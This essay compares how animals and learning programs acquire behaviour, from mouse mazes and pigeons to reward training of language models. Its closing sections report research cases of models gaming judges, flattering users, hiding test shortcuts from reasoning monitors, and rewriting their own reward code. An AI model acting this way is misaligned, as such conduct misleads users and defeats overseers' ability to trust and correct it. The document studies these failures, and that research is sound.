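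On a typical game in this set, programs now learn about as much from two hours of play as a person does. But the set leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still gave its programs 200 million frames on each of ten harder games, the same 38 days of play that DQN had. The human reference is also modest. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), no program had averaged 80% of the human world records, however long it trained.

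The test matches people and programs on the game and the playing time, but not on how much they review what happened. DQN updated its network once every four actions. The newer programs store what they have seen and train on it many times. In *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling*, one program took 17 hours on a graphics card to learn from less than two hours of Breakout, and another took 75. A person may also think about a game between sessions, but nobody has measured how much that adds to their learning.

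### What a learner already knows

People who start a new video game already know about things like keys, ladders and monsters. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and fetches a key, then redrew it so that these things no longer looked familiar. With enough of these cues gone, people took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of about two. A reinforcement learning program had no such knowledge to begin with, so it learned most versions about as fast as the original, though it needed millions of actions.

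This experiment used exactly the same game and varied only how useful prior knowledge was. It suggests that much of the human advantage in new games comes from what people already know rather than from a better way of learning from each reward. But people still finished the redrawn game in far fewer actions than the program, so the prior knowledge that Dubey and colleagues made less useful does not account for the whole gap.

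Animals have prior knowledge too, and some of it is innate. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behavior is innate rather than the product of clever learning. A foal walks within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt without being taught. On this view, an animal that seems to learn a lot from a few examples is mostly learning details that evolution left unspecified, as a rat does when it associates its illness with a taste.

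When exploring the labyrinth, mice preferred to keep going forward and to alternate left and right turns. These habits varied by only about 3% from mouse to mouse, whether or not the maze had water. A simulated walker with the same habits searched about 87% as efficiently as the mice, compared with 60% for a random one. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the habits may be genetic, since mice naturally live in tunnels. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice exploring a new arena learned the shortest way to the shelter before anything had threatened them. They had to learn the layout, but they did not have to learn to prefer a short escape route.

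Engineers now train many networks on huge amounts of data before giving them a particular task, and this pretraining might do for a network what evolution does for an animal. If so, it is unfair to compare an adult mouse with a network that starts from random weights. It is equally unfair to count all of a pretrained network's earlier data but only the mouse's one night in the maze. Even BBF benefits from earlier experience, because researchers have spent more than a decade adjusting their methods on the same Atari games.

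The reply is reasonable, but evolution and pretraining pass on very different things. Zador pointed out that a genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits. In a brain with 10^11 neurons and 1,000 connections from each, naming the target of each connection would take about 37 bits. The full list would take nearly 4 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times as many as the genome holds. Evolution can therefore pass on only compact rules for building a brain, whereas pretraining passes on every weight. An animal's inheritance also comes from what helped its ancestors survive, while a network's comes from the data its engineers collected.

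### When the maze changes shape

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated arena for testing whether artificial agents can apply what they have learned to new problems, with tasks based on experiments in animal cognition. One program learned to solve mazes on a two-by-two grid until it succeeded 99% of the time. Without further training, it succeeded 78% of the time on a three-by-three grid, 55% in a scrambled maze and 41% in a circular one. A second program, trained on a series of increasingly hard mazes, did less well on the two-by-two grid, but its success rate fell much less on the others.

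Zheng and colleagues' mice, by contrast, solved similar new problems within hours. But the tasks and senses differed, and the mice descended from animals that had lived in many kinds of tunnel, while the program had encountered only one kind of maze.

Later studies in the Animal-AI arena gave machines and children the same tests. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues reported in 2022 that children aged 6 to 10 and programs from a competition did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children did better on tasks that required taking a detour or keeping track of a hidden object. In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues found that language models also did worse than children in the arena. Language models have improved so much since then that this result is poor evidence about current ones. It is also hard to tell whether a game is new to a language model, because its training data may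 include descriptions of similar games.

### A robot that chases mice

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a matched comparison. Eight thirsty mice crossed an arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot hunted them and gave them a puff of air if it caught them. The researchers built a simulated copy of the arena, scaled the speeds to match, and let the simulated mouse detect the robot only when the robot was in view. A model-based reinforcement learning program controlled this mouse and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a puff.

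The mice reached the goal without being caught on 86% of runs, and the program on about 80%. But they did it very differently.

| | Mice | Program | Modified program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with waiting near the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average length of a run, in steps | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |

About 70% of the mice's routes followed the walls, and none of the program's did. Mice also avoided the robot after a single puff, whereas the program usually needed several.

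Han and colleagues conclude that the program lacks an instinct for self-preservation, though it may have been maximizing the reward it was given. They made the reward for the goal and the penalty for the puff equal in size because both seemed mild, but nobody knows how a mouse weighs them. The best strategy also depends on the discount factor. If every failed run ends in a puff, a mouse-like strategy earns an average of 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72 after 14 steps, and the program's riskier strategy earns 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 after seven. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the mouse-like strategy is worth more, 0.63 against 0.56. With a factor of 0.95, which favors speed more, the program's strategy is worth more, 0.42 against 0.35.

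The modified program in the table supports this interpretation. Han and colleagues multiplied its bad experiences by 200 during training and penalised situations in which its possible actions had very different values. The modified program then waited about as often as the mice did, though it still used the middle of the arena more. They designed these changes after seeing how the mice behaved, so the match does not show that mice use the same mechanisms. The overlap figure also measures only which places the program visited, not how often.

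ChatGPT-4 was also tested in the simulated arena, in fewer runs. It wrote that it was "moving cautiously" but set off without waiting, much like the unmodified program. Any text about mice and predators in its training data did not make it behave like a mouse. A much newer model might do better.

Motives are hard to match in other tasks as well. In the Morris water maze, a rodent swims around a pool until it finds a hidden platform. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that simulated agents sometimes circled at a fixed distance from the walls, as mice and people do. But a swimming mouse wants to get out of the water, and the agents' only incentive was the reward at the goal, so the paper considers them more like rodents searching on dry land.

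### Pigeons, monkeys and simple rules

Similar behaviour can also suggest that a simple mechanism is enough. Crair describes an experiment in which Edward Wasserman trained pigeons to sort discs covered with stripes of various widths and tilts. No easy rule separated the groups. The pigeons learned to sort the discs by practice, but several undergraduates failed because their prior knowledge of how categories usually work kept them looking for a rule. Most of the students eventually succeeded after they gave up on rules.

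Wasserman, Kain and O'Donoghue, in *Resolving the associative learning paradox by category learning in pigeons*, credit such success to the power and flexibility of associative learning. The paradox, noted by the biologist Johan Lind, is that biologists call associative learning too simple to explain clever animals, while computer scientists use it to build clever machines. Turner and Wasserman (2023), in *The pigeon as a machine*, then gave a simple associative model the same category tasks as the pigeons, including some that seem to need advanced attention. They report that the model's learning closely fitted the birds'.

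This comparison matched the tasks well. Its result can be explained without assuming that pigeons use elaborate reasoning to sort discs. However, a good fit cannot show that the pigeon's brain uses the model's rule, and the comparison covers only picture sorting. Pigeons learn these categories well, but they also keep pecking a lit key when pecking it loses them food.

Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, asked what conditions a program must face before it makes decisions as monkeys do. They used a standard monkey task in which some of the dots on a screen drift left or right while the rest jump about at random, and the animal looks left or right to report the direction. A careful observer adds up evidence over many frames. The program saw only the pixels, could answer left, answer right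 or wait, and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

Like monkeys, the trained programs were faster and more accurate when more dots moved together. Programs with a higher discount factor waited longer and made fewer mistakes. In the part of the network with memory, activity in many units rose faster when the motion was stronger, as it does in neurons in one area of a monkey's brain. The programs also changed their choices, and these changes corrected a mistake more often than they caused one. In a version with a simulated arm, the critic's prediction of reward followed the same pattern as people's ratings of their own confidence.

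Wispinski and colleagues did not train the programs to copy any of this, which makes the resemblance more impressive than the one Han and colleagues produced. Programs that trained only on perfectly clear motion did not, on average, learn to combine frames, and neither did programs whose networks had no memory. The resemblance seems to come partly from the problem, since adding up evidence is close to the best way for any animal or program to judge noisy motion. However, the programs, which had no nerve or muscle delays, responded much faster and more consistently than animals.

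The programs began to combine frames after roughly a million steps, which is less than five hours of watching dots at 60 steps a second. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, monkeys take several months to learn this kind of task. However, a monkey has to discover what the experimenter wants, while the programs had only three possible actions.

### Animals that differ from the average

Most of these comparisons use an average animal and an average program. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, argue that this leaves out important, consistent differences between individual animals. Some are bolder or faster, and others more careful. Engineers usually treat differences between training runs as noise and report the best run or the average. Feigenbaum and colleagues' program improves its score by averaging five learners into one.

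Chance early experiences can produce lasting differences between identical learners. Suppose a new food is good 60% of the time, worth 1, and bad 40% of the time, worth −1. Each learner tries it once and eats it again only if its stored value is above 0. After one bite, 40% of the learners avoid the food and so never discover that it is worth 0.2 on average. Govoni and colleagues call this the hot stove effect. A group average at that point would describe a learner that eats the food 60% of the time, although each actual learner either eats it whenever it is offered or avoids it.

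Average learning curves can be misleading. The curve for the labyrinth mice was smooth, but at least five of the ten thirsty mice suddenly began taking long, direct routes to the water, each at a different time. Liebana and colleagues' mice also differed from one another, settling on strategies that worked about equally well. The labyrinth mice explored in very similar ways, however, so a model needs to explain why animals differ in some respects and hardly at all in others.

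Govoni and colleagues review several ways to produce such differences, including giving learners several conflicting goals, letting them track the whole range of possible rewards, and letting them interact with one another. Their paper is an argument, not an experiment. Some of them have found a range of equally good strategies in simulated evolving populations, but have not tested whether the same variety appears when each agent learns by itself.

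### Which gaps remain

Programs can now learn many Atari games with no more playing time than people need, but not the hardest ones. They may need less practice than monkeys on the moving-dots task. Two other gaps look more persistent. Mice learned to avoid the robot after one puff, and they found their way home from an unfamiliar maze at the first attempt, which a program that learns only from stored values cannot do. A designer could narrow both gaps by building in a fear of predators or a map, but the mice already had whatever they needed. It is uncertain whether machines still lag at carrying skills over to new tasks, because the Animal-AI results are from 2024 and earlier.

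Whether a mouse learns a maze faster than a machine depends on the measure. The mouse needs fewer rewards than most programs, but not fewer than one that can identify which junction it is in. Its learning looks less remarkable when measured by the number of decisions it makes. A full comparison would also include the mouse's evolution and the machine's pretraining, but there is no common unit for measuring the two.

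Researchers could partly settle the question by testing learning programs in a simulated copy of Rosenberg and colleagues' maze, giving them only a mouse's touch, smell and sense of movement. They could start some programs from random weights and train others on many different tunnels first, then report both decisions and rewards for every run. If the pretrained programs learned the route as quickly as mice, prior experience would be enough to explain the mice's speed. If they were slower, mice would probably have a better way of learning as well as a better start.

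## Language models trained with reward

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, trains on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes before it receives any reward. No dog or mouse learns in this order, but the rule that then turns reward into changed behaviour closely resembles Thorndike's law of effect.

### From prediction to reward

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a passage of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and backpropagation changes its weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy*, from October 2025, host Dwarkesh Patel said that Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

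This first stage, called pretraining, produces a program that continues documents. Engineers then train it on example conversations, again by prediction. Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, recalled being astonished that a little of this training turned the program into an assistant that kept its earlier knowledge.

The next stage of training uses reward. The model writes its own answers, and another program scores them. When quality is a matter of judgement, the score comes from a reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Christiano and colleagues had used this method to teach backflips. For a maths problem, the score can come from an automatic check that gives 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. For computer code, the check may be a set of tests.

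### The policy-gradient update

The basic rule for learning from these scores, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is

change in weights = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log probability

The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make the answer just given more likely. The baseline is an estimate of the usual reward. An answer whose reward is above the baseline becomes more likely, and one whose reward is below it becomes less likely.

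Suppose a model chooses between two words, and the gap between their scores determines their probabilities. If the chosen word had probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the gap is 1 − p. Let p be 0.2, the baseline 0.25 and the learning rate 0.5. If the reward is 1, the gap moves by 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.3 in the word's favour, raising its probability to 0.25. If the reward is 0, the gap moves 0.1 the other way and the probability falls to 0.18. The factor 1 − p is the "remaining distance" in Bush and Mosteller's 1951 rule, though they applied it to the probability rather than the gap.

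Unlike Thorndike's law, the update uses a baseline. A reward equal to the baseline changes nothing, much as Kamin's rats learned little from an outcome they already expected. Thorndike's law also concerns the same situation when it recurs, but a language model uses the same weights in every conversation, so a reward for one answer can change its behaviour in situations that look quite different.

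### Eight answers to one question

In one common method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model answers each question several times. The program subtracts the group's average reward, the baseline, from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The weight is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 for a right answer and (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58 for a wrong one.

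| Right answers out of 8 | Weight of a right answer | Weight of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, so engineers need questions it sometimes answers correctly. For the same reason, Skinner required a pigeon to do only things it was already likely to do.

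Every token of an answer gets the same weight. If a right answer includes two false starts and a lucky guess, all of them receive +1.73. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because the program gets a single number at the end of a long piece of work and spreads it over everything in that work. He argued that a person would go back over the solution and work out which parts had gone well. Synapses in the striatum also assign credit more selectively, because their eligibility traces give most of it to activity in the last second or so.

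The rule still works because the weights on useless steps tend to cancel out. Suppose a pointless phrase appears in one of the two right answers and three of the six wrong ones. Its total weight is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about zero. A useful step that appears in one right answer and one wrong answer gets 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15. In any single group, a pointless phrase may get a positive total weight by chance, so the method needs a great many answers, and Karpathy's complaint about this waste is fair.

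### How a model's training differs from a dog's

A language model begins reward training with patterns learned from human writing, including descriptions of cheating, flattery and reward itself, while a dog begins with what it has inherited and experienced. A small amount of reward can therefore bring out complicated behaviour that the model already had the means to produce, such as following a written rule, which no trainer could get a dog to do this way.

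How much an animal wants a reward depends partly on what its body needs. Rats approached the salt lever only when they were short of sodium, and a dog that has eaten enough stops working for biscuits. A language model has no bodily needs, and its thousandth correct answer receives the same score as its first unless an engineer changes the rule.

A dog sees, smells and eats the biscuit it is given as a reward. In the usual set-up for language models, the training algorithm uses the reward score to calculate changes to the model's weights, and the model never receives the score as input.

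The eight answers come from eight runs of the same weights, and one update combines their results, so every copy of the model benefits from the others' successes. An animal can't try the same moment in eight ways and has to compare a reward with its own past. Thorndike's cats also learned nothing from watching another cat escape.

Engineers usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so its trained behaviour does not fade even though it receives no more reward. A dog, by contrast, eventually stops sitting if its trainer stops giving treats.

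### Sutton and Karpathy on animals and ghosts

Richard Sutton thinks the last of these differences is a fundamental mistake. He explained his objections to language models on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025. Karpathy (2025) replied within days in *Animals vs Ghosts*.

Sutton wants a machine that learns as an animal does, by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting for as long as it runs. He argues most convincingly that animals are never given the exact output they should produce, a point he developed in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview he gave with Javed, his former student and business partner. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but can't tell the child which muscles to move to say "Paris". Javed added that the teacher's own movements would be wrong for the child because their mouths differ. The child has to find the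 right movements by trying. Pretraining, by contrast, gives a language model the exact output it should have produced, trillions of times over.

He and Javed also argue that the world is far too complicated for any training set to cover, so any machine will meet something its makers did not foresee. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A program with frozen weights could not relearn a skill in this way.

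Karpathy agrees that animals do not learn from examples of correct movements. But like Zador, he thinks that evolution builds in most of an animal's abilities before birth. A newborn zebra would make little progress if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning program does. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but they can give a network a usable starting point by training it to imitate documents from the internet. Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution". He thinks it produces a different kind of mind, a "ghost" distilled from human writing, which may end up as different from an animal as an aeroplane is from a bird.

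Supporters of Sutton's view can cite AlphaZero, a program that learned Go without human games and beat a predecessor that had started by learning from them. Karpathy replies that Go is a small, closed world with fixed rules, so success there is weak evidence that a program could learn from scratch in a messy world.

Patel raised a better objection in the October interview. He said that evolution mostly passes on a way of learning, because the genome is so small, whereas pretraining seems to pass on knowledge. Karpathy answered that pretraining does both, because the network learns facts and also picks up general procedures, such as continuing a new pattern after a few examples in the prompt. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures.

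Sutton's claim about animals is right for actions but too strong for predictions. Nobody shows a dog the correct muscle movements, but classical conditioning resembles supervised learning, because the arrival of food shows the dog what it should have predicted. Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism* that many AI systems that seem to learn without labels construct their own targets, and he suggests that similar methods may exist in nature. For example, an animal that constantly predicts what it will see next would get plenty of targets from what it then sees.

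In a later Dwarkesh Podcast episode, Patel likened imitation to reinforcement learning, calling it "short horizon RL" with an episode one token long. The equations are similar, since pretraining also moves the weights along the gradient of a log probability. But in reinforcement learning the model has to produce the right token before it can be rewarded for it. A model that gives that token a probability of 0.001 would need about a thousand tries to produce it, whereas in pretraining the text supplies it the first time.

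By 2026 the two sides disagreed less about pretraining than their slogans suggested. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should be friends. He called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, but estimated that fluent language is only about a quarter of intelligence. Javed said that engineers could do as much pretraining as they liked, as long as the model kept learning afterwards. He named two coding models from the company Cursor as partial exceptions to the usual practice of freezing a model's weights after training, because Cursor updates them with data from their users. But each update combines data from many people, and Javed wants a model that can learn something from a single person.

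Updating a network on one example at a time tends to damage what it has already learned. To prevent this, Sutton proposes giving every weight its own learning rate, which the program also learns, so that most weights hardly change. The program would also keep adding units with random weights to replace the variety lost in training. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such a system and hope to have it working within a couple of years.

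Karpathy was still using the ghost comparison in a talk in April 2026. *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, a set of notes on the talk, reports his remark that yelling at a model doesn't make it work better or worse. Taken literally, this is too simple, because any change in the wording of a request can change the answer. But his broader point holds, because a shout frightens a dog through its body, and a model has no such body.

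### What reward has taught by accident

Karpathy also told the Dwarkesh Podcast about a project in which one language model solved maths problems and another judged the solutions to set the first model's reward. The reward jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly but ended in "dhdhdhdh", which the judge marked as certainly correct. The judge's training had included no such strings, so its scores for them were arbitrary, and the first model had found the error by chance and learned to exploit it. Engineers can add the string to the judge's training data, labelled as wrong, but the new judge will have other weak points. Karpathy thought engineers could train against such a judge for 10 or 20 steps, but not for hundreds.

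Accidents also happen in models released to the public. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The users who gave these ratings had trained the model without meaning to, like the mother in Skinner's example who taught her child to shout.

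Rewarding one bad habit can also produce others. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reward on real tasks from the company's own training. When the model began to cheat, it also did worse on tests for quite different faults that had not been rewarded, such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. These faults did not grow in the same way in a comparison run that discouraged cheating.

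*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with openly available models. The models learned to cheat consistently, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some tests and some runs. Cheating can therefore lead to wider misbehaviour, but whether it does depends on details that researchers do not yet understand.

Anthropic's researchers found that one remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. It still cheated, but it mostly did not develop the other faults. Because the instructions differed, the model learned something different from the same reward for the same act. Ho and Cushman's volunteers had used praise as though a virtual dog would work out what they meant by it. The meaning of the situation apparently does affect what a language model learns from a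 reward, which is very different from the cases of Thorndike's cats and the circling bicycle.

### A penalty on the wrong output

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can show a reader that the model is about to take a shortcut, such as making tests pass without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning too.

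Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things. If shortcuts increased at the same rate as their signs, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The model used far fewer of the telltale words, but on this assumption it mentioned almost as many shortcuts as before, and all of the growth was in shortcuts that a reader of its reasoning would miss.

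In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any released model, but the result agrees with an experiment OpenAI published in 2025. Researchers deliberately penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, and it stopped writing about that intention but continued to cheat.

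A penalty can have this effect even if it isn't aimed at cheating. In the experiment with openly available models, the researchers sometimes penalised a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The penalised models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. That reasoning was presumably closer to what the original model would have written.

Trainers have long known that punishment can teach the wrong thing if it comes at the wrong time. Richard Solomon and two colleagues (1968) swatted hungry puppies with a rolled-up newspaper for eating forbidden meat, either at the first touch or seconds later. All the puppies learned to leave the meat alone while the experimenter was there. After the experimenter left, the puppies hit at the first touch avoided the meat for about two weeks, while those hit 15 seconds late avoided it for only a few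 minutes.

The comparison with Google's accident is partly fair. In both cases the learner behaved well by the trainer's measure, and the forbidden behavior continued where the trainer could not see it. But Google's penalty failed because it covered an output that Google had not meant it to cover, not because it was late. The training method gives every token in an answer the same weight, so delay within the answer makes no difference.

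A dog punished for growling is a closer match. Trainers caution that it may stop growling but stay just as frightened, and then bite without warning. This advice rests more on their experience than on controlled experiments. The match is imperfect because a growl only expresses the dog's fear, while a model's written reasoning also helps it reach the answer. Penalizing the reasoning could therefore change how the model solves problems as well as what it reveals.

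### Does a rewarded model want reward?

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argued against inferring that a model trained with reward wants reward and would seize control of its own score if it could. The inference seems natural because a dog that has learned tricks for food wants food.

Turner's argument starts from the fact that reward is a number used to change a model's weights after the model has acted. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations that led it to do so were about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those. The robot may come to seek tidy floors, or something else that accompanied reward in training. It would come to seek the reward itself only if thoughts about reward had guided some of the actions that earned it. Turner also pointed out that many people avoid a drug because they know it would be intensely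 rewarding.

The dog does not really support the inference Turner was attacking. A dog wants a biscuit, but a program's reward number corresponds to a signal in the dog's brain, which most dogs have never had the chance to pursue directly. The rats that pressed a bar to stimulate their own dopamine pathways sought the stimulation only after they had pressed the bar and felt the result. This fits Turner's account, since the stimulation strengthens whatever behavior came before it. The danger could arise in the same way, because a model that once tampered with its score and got a high reward would become more likely to do it again.

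Ajeya Cotra had made the opposing case in the same month. Human graders make mistakes, and a model that aims at whatever they will reward can exploit those mistakes. If graders wrongly reward a bad answer on 5 tasks in 100, a model that aims at the score can collect all 100 rewards, while one that always does what the graders really want will miss 5, so training would favour the model that aims at the score. This argument is stronger for language models than for animals, because a language model has already learned from its training text how people train such models and does not have to discover the idea of reward by chance, as a rat has to discover the bar.

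Other critics replied that some programs are designed to seek reward. EfficientZero, for example, learns to predict reward in Atari games and then searches for the plan with the highest prediction. Such a program literally pursues its estimate of reward. Turner had made his claim only about policy-gradient methods, so this reply limits the scope of his conclusion but does not refute it.

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to game one kind of score can lead a model to tamper with another. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, first by flattery and later by altering a checklist. They then gave it access to a mock-up of the code that set its own reward. It rewrote the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700, although it had never received a reward for doing that. A model without the earlier training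 never did so in 100,000 trials. The earlier training therefore did lead to tampering, but only rarely. The result does not show that reward was the model's goal, because the model may have learned a more general habit of editing any file that kept it from a good result.

Cheating on tests is ambiguous in the same way, because a model that cheats might be seeking reward or might just have learned to make tests pass. A version of Adams and Dickinson's experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could convince a trained model that passing the tests will now lower its reward. A model that seeks reward should then stop trying to pass them, as the rats stopped pressing for food that had made them ill, while a model that has only learned to pass tests should continue.

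Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of possible brain-like AI, agrees with Turner that a learner need not want its reward signal. He concludes that designers should think harder about the rule that produces it. In his account, evolved circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem calculate reward, and the rest of the brain learns from it. Some of these circuits make people care about each other, so the thought of a friend's disappointment can be unpleasant even if the friend will never find out.

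Byrnes contrasts this with rewards that depend only on what an observer could see, which he calls "behaviourist". A learner that is penalised only when someone catches it stealing may just as easily learn to avoid getting caught as learn not to steal. He raised this objection in 2025 to a proposal by David Silver and Sutton, who wanted future agents to learn from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, with people's feedback determining which measurements count. Byrnes argued that a capable agent would find ways its users would hate to raise the measurements or the feedback.

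Byrnes proposes instead a reward that depends partly on what the learner is thinking, as he believes human social feelings do. Neuroscientists do not yet know how the brain does this, and Byrnes has no finished design for a machine. Google's accident shows one difficulty, because a penalty reached something like the model's thoughts and the model learned to write them differently. People have a milder version of this problem, since someone who has treated a friend badly can escape the guilt by not thinking about the friend.
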